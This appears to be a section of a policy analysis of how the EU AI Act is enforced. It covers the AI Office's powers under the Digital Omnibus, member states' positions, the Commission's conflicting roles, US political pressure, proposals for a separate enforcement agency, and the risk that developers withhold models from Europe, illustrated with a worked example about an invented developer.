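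The Commission has been only somewhat faster than national data protection authorities. Its fines under the Digital Services Act took about two years, compared with about three for the GDPR fines on Amazon and Meta. Legislators have also tried to speed up the GDPR system rather than replace it, through a 2025 regulation that will normally give authorities 15 months to handle a cross-border case. Slow enforcement alone would not have justified a central authority, but the shortage of specialists makes the case for one much stronger for AI models than for personal data, which every shop and hospital handles.

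### What national authorities do better

National authorities know the places where people use AI systems. A Polish labour inspector can interview staff in Polish and knows the employment law that a recruitment system has to follow. National authorities also have courts and police nearby. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the Commission needs national help to use physical force against a company that resists an inspection. This matters more for systems than for models, because the Commission has no power to inspect a model provider's premises.

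When several authorities enforce a law, one can act even if the others don't. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored service four weeks later with clearer privacy information and an age check. No other EU authority had gone that far. Italy could still do the same under data protection law, but under the AI Act no member state could restrict a model if the Commission chose not to act.

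When the Commission proposed the Omnibus, data protection authorities warned that national authorities might be unable to step in on AI systems if the AI Office did not act, according to Abreu Advogados' *opinion on the proposed digital omnibus on ai regulation*. The EU's data protection board and supervisor (EDPB and EDPS, 2026) also wanted the law to define the Office's role clearly, so that it would not overlap with the supervisor's own oversight of EU institutions.

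### What governments wanted from the Omnibus

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, and the Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026, according to Mondaq's timeline. Governments argued mainly about AI systems such as ChatGPT. The Commission kept its exclusive power over models, which dates from the original Act.

In February 2026, 21 governments sent written comments to the Council. Several disliked the proposal to give the AI Office more systems to supervise. The final text met some of their demands.

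| Government | What it wanted | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Leave the financial sector to its existing supervisors | Exception for certain systems that financial institutions provide |
| Netherlands | Keep the Office away from companies and public bodies that only use AI | The Office supervises users only if they are also the provider or belong to its group |
| Austria | Exclude police, migration and courts, and hold the Office to the same independence rules as national authorities | Exceptions for police, border authorities and courts, but no such independence rules |
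| Estonia | Limit the Office to cross-border cases | Not adopted |
| Ireland | Let the Office act on large platforms only if the home country has not | Not adopted |
| Poland | Stop companies from escaping supervision by splitting a model and a system between subsidiaries | The Office's competence covers the whole undertaking |
| Slovakia | Let national authorities raise concerns on their own initiative | They can request action, and the Office must reply within four months |
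| Spain | Guard against conflicts if the Commission both certifies and polices high-risk systems | The Commission must give the certification tests to independent bodies |

France reserved its position, and Sweden worried that the Office's requests for help could overwhelm its authorities. Germany favoured centralisation more than the table shows. It supported having the Office supervise systems on very large platforms and most systems from providers of models with systemic risk. But it objected that, under the proposal, the choice of supervisor would depend on who developed the model, regardless of the system's risk.

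Ireland urged the EU to wait until it could judge whether the similar division of powers under the Digital Services Act had worked. The request was reasonable, but Ireland also had a national interest in it, because it is the home country of many large platforms and so had the most supervisory power to lose.

The compromise therefore leaves the Office in charge of the large companies and returns the most sensitive public functions to national authorities. It also lets the Office borrow investigators from those authorities, with their agreement, and ask them to carry out inspections on its behalf. The four-month deadline only partly addresses the concern about a single point of failure, because a national authority cannot take over a case that the Office declines.

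Some overlaps also remain when one body enforces several laws. According to the Omnibus's recitals, the Commission may use information obtained in a Digital Services Act case under the AI Act only if the company agrees. In July 2026 the Commission decided how Google must anonymise search data that it shares with rivals. The decision does not resolve what would happen if a national data protection authority found those safeguards inadequate, a question raised in European Law Blog's *Overlapping GDPR and DMA Competences to Assess Anonymisation*.

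### One institution with many jobs

The Commission proposes AI legislation, writes the guidelines on it and imposes the fines. It promotes European AI companies, and in February 2025 it announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for investment in AI. It also negotiates trade with the countries where most frontier developers are based. In spring 2026, it was asking Anthropic for access to Mythos while preparing to supervise the company.

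Each of the Commission's roles could affect a case. Fining a provider for an inadequate safety test might discourage the investment the Commission wants to attract. If its own guidelines were unclear, it would have a reason to blame the provider instead. A fine on an American company could also complicate a trade agreement, and the commissioners for trade and industry belong to the college that takes the Commission's most important decisions.

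Austria told the other governments that the AI Office could not "by any stretch" count as independent of political functions. Article 70 of the Act requires national authorities to act independently, impartially and without bias. Austria wanted the same requirements to apply to the Office when it supervises AI systems, but the legislators added only a promise of adequate resources.

The EU treaties protect the Commission's independence by barring commissioners from taking instructions from any government, so neither Ireland nor France can lawfully tell them to drop a case. In competition law, the Commission has both investigated and punished companies for decades. In *Schindler*, a 2013 cartel case, the Court of Justice held that this was compatible with the right to a fair trial because the EU courts can fully review the Commission's decision. The same kind of review should protect a model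 provider from an unjustified fine. It is unlikely to help people who think the Commission should have opened a case but didn't, because courts rarely force an authority to use a discretionary power.

The Omnibus negotiations widened that discretion for AI systems. An earlier draft required the Office to start proceedings whenever it had reasonable grounds for suspicion. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reports that the governments changed this duty to a power to investigate. The final text kept the change. A small office needs to choose its cases, but this discretion also makes it easier to avoid politically awkward ones.

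According to Zenner and Koomen, technology companies' spending on lobbying in Brussels rose from €97 million in 2021 to €151 million in 2025, and the five largest American platforms averaged more than one meeting a day with the Commission. *Regulating AI Agents* also mentions concerns that leading American developers had privileged access to the drafting of the Code of Practice. Some contact is unavoidable, because the AI Office relies on conversations with developers to learn how their models work. Companies evidently think lobbying is worth the money, but the spending figures are not evidence of which decisions it changed.

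### How bank and money-laundering supervisors differ

The EU has given other central supervisors more protection. The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises more than 110 of the largest banks in the euro area and other participating countries. The Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), a new agency in Frankfurt, will directly supervise up to 40 financial companies from 2028.

| | AI Office | ECB bank supervision | AMLA |
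|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment of its head | The Commission appoints an official | The ECB proposes a chair, Parliament approves and the Council appoints | The Commission makes a shortlist, Parliament approves and the Council appoints |
| Term | No fixed term in the AI Act | Five years, not renewable | Four years, renewable once |
| Budget | General EU budget | Fees from banks | EU budget and fees from financial companies |
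| Instructions | From the Commission's leadership | None from EU institutions or governments | None from EU institutions or governments |
| Accountability to Parliament | Through the responsible commissioner | Annual report and hearings with the chair | Annual report and hearings with the chair |

A chair with a fixed term can refuse a powerful politician's request more easily than an official whose superiors decide their next post. Fees protect a supervisor from budget cuts but make it depend on the industry for money. The Office's 38 planned extra posts, by contrast, still need approval in the EU's 2027 budget, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

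Two of the ECB's own jobs also conflicted, because a central bank might keep interest rates low to help the banks it supervises. Legislators therefore required it to separate its supervisory staff from those working on monetary policy. The AI Act does not require a similar separation between the officials who supervise AI developers and those who promote AI.

Bank supervision also offers a way to combine central and national enforcement. Teams of ECB and national staff supervise the largest banks together, while national authorities handle most of the smaller ones. The AI Office could partly copy these mixed teams by borrowing national experts, if member states had any to spare.

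The comparison is limited because bank supervisors have detailed capital rules and long experience of how banks fail. The AI Office has little experience to draw on, yet it has to decide how much risk from a new model Europe should accept. Defenders of the present arrangement can argue that this decision is partly political, and that whoever makes it should answer to Parliament. Parliament can dismiss the Commission as a whole, but it can't dismiss the head of an independent authority over an unpopular decision.

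### Pressure from the US government

In February 2025 Donald Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations that he considered unfair to American companies. In April the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission opposing the draft Code of Practice. The Commission published the Code in July anyway.

US pressure also targeted individuals. In December 2025, weeks after the Commission fined X, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the United States, along with four campaigners against online hate and disinformation. Officials who might later want to work or travel there could see this as a warning.

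After the Commission announced its €890 million fine on Google in July 2026, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. In September the US Justice Department applied to support X's lawsuit against its €120 million fine. Boston 25 News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* quotes a department official who accused the Commission of reaching companies outside its jurisdiction. The Commission replied that it had plenty of evidence and did not expect the case to affect trade talks. Joining a lawsuit is a more legitimate form of pressure than a tariff threat, because judges assess the argument. If the court accepted the department's argument, the ruling could weaken the Commission's power over AI developers based outside the EU.

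Most of the evidence that pressure has worked concerns the timing of decisions. According to Reuters, the Commission postponed its €2.95 billion competition fine on Google in September 2025 after the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected. It issued the fine four days later than planned. Zenner and Koomen also write that tariff threats made the Commission hesitate over its Apple and Meta decisions in spring 2025.

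Their most serious example is the Google fine of July 2026. They report, citing the German newspaper Handelsblatt, that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen personally delayed a decision her competition officials had prepared early in the year. More than 30 civil society groups called this a capitulation. If the account is right, political intervention delayed the fine by several months, though Google also kept offering changes to its search results, and reviewing those would have taken time anyway.

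An effect on the size of fines is much harder to demonstrate. The fines on American companies under the Digital Markets Act were each between 1% and 2% of the legal maximum, while those on the Chinese-owned Temu and AliExpress under the Digital Services Act were about 7%. The two laws prohibit different things, so the gap may not reflect favourable treatment of Americans. The Commission's 2025 competition fine on Google, imposed in the same political climate, was about 9% of the maximum.

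The record therefore suggests that the Commission delayed a few cases, though some of the evidence comes from anonymous officials. It does not show that the Commission abandoned enforcement. It also leaves out any investigations that officials never proposed because they expected trouble. The planned AI Act proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic may soon test the Commission's independence, since Bloomberg expects them to increase tension with Washington. If the Commission delays them beyond January without a legal or technical explanation, it will be reasonable to suspect political interference, although the delay alone would not prove it.

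### Enforce early or cooperate first

In July 2026, just before the AI Office's powers began, researchers and civil society groups sent an open letter to von der Leyen and Virkkunen. According to Soares, it urged them to use the powers "with confidence and resolve" and argued that the system would lose credibility without penalties in appropriate cases.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The signatories wanted to make their point before the first decisions so that it would not sound like criticism after the event. Touzet recommended that the Office focus its few staff on the most capable models and start with areas such as cyber risk. She also warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because no visible accident had happened yet.

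The Commission preferred what one official called a "constructive dialogue", which has advantages for a small office. A developer that trusts the Office may explain a problem before anyone asks, and it can change a model in weeks, while a contested case takes years. Losing an early court case would also damage the authority the Office was trying to establish.

But dialogue works poorly if companies expect no consequences. Outsiders also can't easily judge it, because they can't see whether a developer changed its tests or only attended meetings. Some companies avoided the August questions because they had been in close contact with the Office. That may have saved time or rewarded good relations with the Office more than safety work.

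The two sides disagree less than the letter's tone suggests, because its signatories wanted penalties only where appropriate. By early December the Office had not opened a case or ordered any change. Touzet's six months end in early February. Opening a well-prepared case by then would satisfy much of the letter's demand without requiring a hasty fine.

### Burden and legal certainty

Many companies want less regulation altogether. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause in major parts of the AI Act, including the rules on models. The Omnibus delayed only the rules for high-risk systems. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that those rules are too demanding and that the Omnibus only postponed them. This criticism is weaker for models, because the strictest duties there apply to a few companies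 that can afford large compliance teams.

Legal uncertainty is a stronger objection. A provider can spend heavily on testing and still not know whether the Commission will consider its methods "state-of-the-art". A central authority at least gives the provider one answer instead of 27 national ones. The Commission could reduce the uncertainty by publishing examples of adequate and inadequate tests, and its first reasoned decisions would also help. Companies that complain about vague rules could therefore benefit from early cases, provided that the Commission starts with clear breaches and does not punish a provider for misinterpreting a vague duty.

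### Proposals for a separate agency

Zenner and Koomen want to move enforcement out of the Commission's main departments in two steps. They count 171 EU digital laws and 315 bodies that enforce them, with 597 overlapping mandates. Zenner advises Voss, the member of the European Parliament who has pressed for a larger AI Office, but the article gives Zenner's personal views.

Zenner and Koomen propose starting in 2027 with a forum where the EU-level bodies for data protection, platforms, AI, cybersecurity and competition could share evidence and methods. The Commission would chair it but have no vote. Britain already has such a forum for four regulators. The EU version would be cheap and quick to set up, but they accept that it could not bind anyone or resist foreign pressure.

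One proposal would turn the European Health and Digital Executive Agency, which mostly manages funding programmes, into a Digital Enforcement Agency during the 2028 to 2034 EU budget period. The new agency could investigate and fine very large online services and providers of general-purpose models. The existing agency was chosen partly because nobody has a strong interest in keeping it as it is.

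The plan faces a legal obstacle. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice held that an EU institution may not delegate wide discretionary powers to another body. The Court relaxed this rule somewhat in 2014, when it let ESMA keep a power to ban certain trades because the law defined the conditions precisely. ESMA also has little discretion when it fines credit rating agencies, because it must follow rigid bands. Judging whether a developer tested its model well enough requires far more discretion than either of these powers.

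An executive agency would be an especially awkward choice because, under current EU law, the Commission supervises such agencies and cannot give them tasks that involve political discretion. Legislators would have to change that law or create a different kind of agency, and would probably have to write more precise duties and fining rules into the AI Act. They could instead let an agency prepare decisions for the Commission to approve, but the Commission could then delay a sensitive fine much as it can now.

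A new agency would also take years to build and would compete for the same scarce specialists. It would not stop the US government from threatening tariffs, but it could make the threats less useful, because the Commission's trade negotiators could truthfully say they had no power over the case.

Some improvements would not need a new agency. The Commission could publish a rule barring its trade officials from taking part in AI Act cases, record every contact with foreign governments about a case, and explain any long delay after its investigators have finished. These measures would leave the final decision with politicians but make interference easier to detect.

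### The risk that developers withhold models

Developers can also put pressure on the Commission by keeping products out of Europe. They have done so before, mostly because of data protection and competition rules.

| Product | Release elsewhere | Availability in the EU | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Data protection |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 vision models | September 2024 | Licence excluded companies and individuals based in the EU | Data protection |
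| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Digital Markets Act |

Bard reached the EU about four months after its launch elsewhere, and Apple Intelligence after about five. Such delays are short for a phone feature, but a leading model may be out of date by then. A company can also exclude Europe for longer, as happened with the Llama models. None of these three cases resulted from the AI Act's rules on models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in the EU at the same time as elsewhere, although those rules had just begun to apply. The broadest withdrawal so far came in June 2026, when Anthropic switched off its most advanced models worldwide because of an American order.

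Fines alone give most large developers little reason to leave. Let T be a developer's worldwide turnover, s the share of it from the EU, m the profit margin on those sales and p the yearly chance of a maximum fine. Staying is more profitable if

m × s × T > p × 0.03 × T

The expected fine and the profit from Europe are both measured as shares of worldwide turnover, so the amount of turnover doesn't affect the comparison. Orvane, the invented developer from earlier sections, makes 8% of its sales in Europe at a margin of 50%, so its European profit is 4% of turnover. With a 20% chance of the maximum fine, it expects to lose 0.6% of turnover. Leaving would be cheaper only if Europe accounted for less than 1.2% of its sales. The calculation ignores the cost of compliance, which favours leaving, and the customers Orvane would lose to rivals that stayed, which favours staying. A developer with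 very few European customers is more likely to leave.

Withholding one model costs a company much less than leaving the market. Orvane could sell its older models in Europe and offer the newest only in America until it had finished the paperwork. European companies would then have weaker tools than their competitors, including for defence against cyberattacks. Because the Commission wants Europeans to use advanced AI, this would put more pressure on it than on a supervisor whose only job was enforcement.

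A delay can also serve the Act's purpose if the developer uses the time to finish a safety test. But a dangerous model kept off the European market can still affect Europe. Criminals could use the American version to attack a hospital in Lyon, and the AI Office might have no power to demand access to the model because Orvane had never placed it on the EU market.
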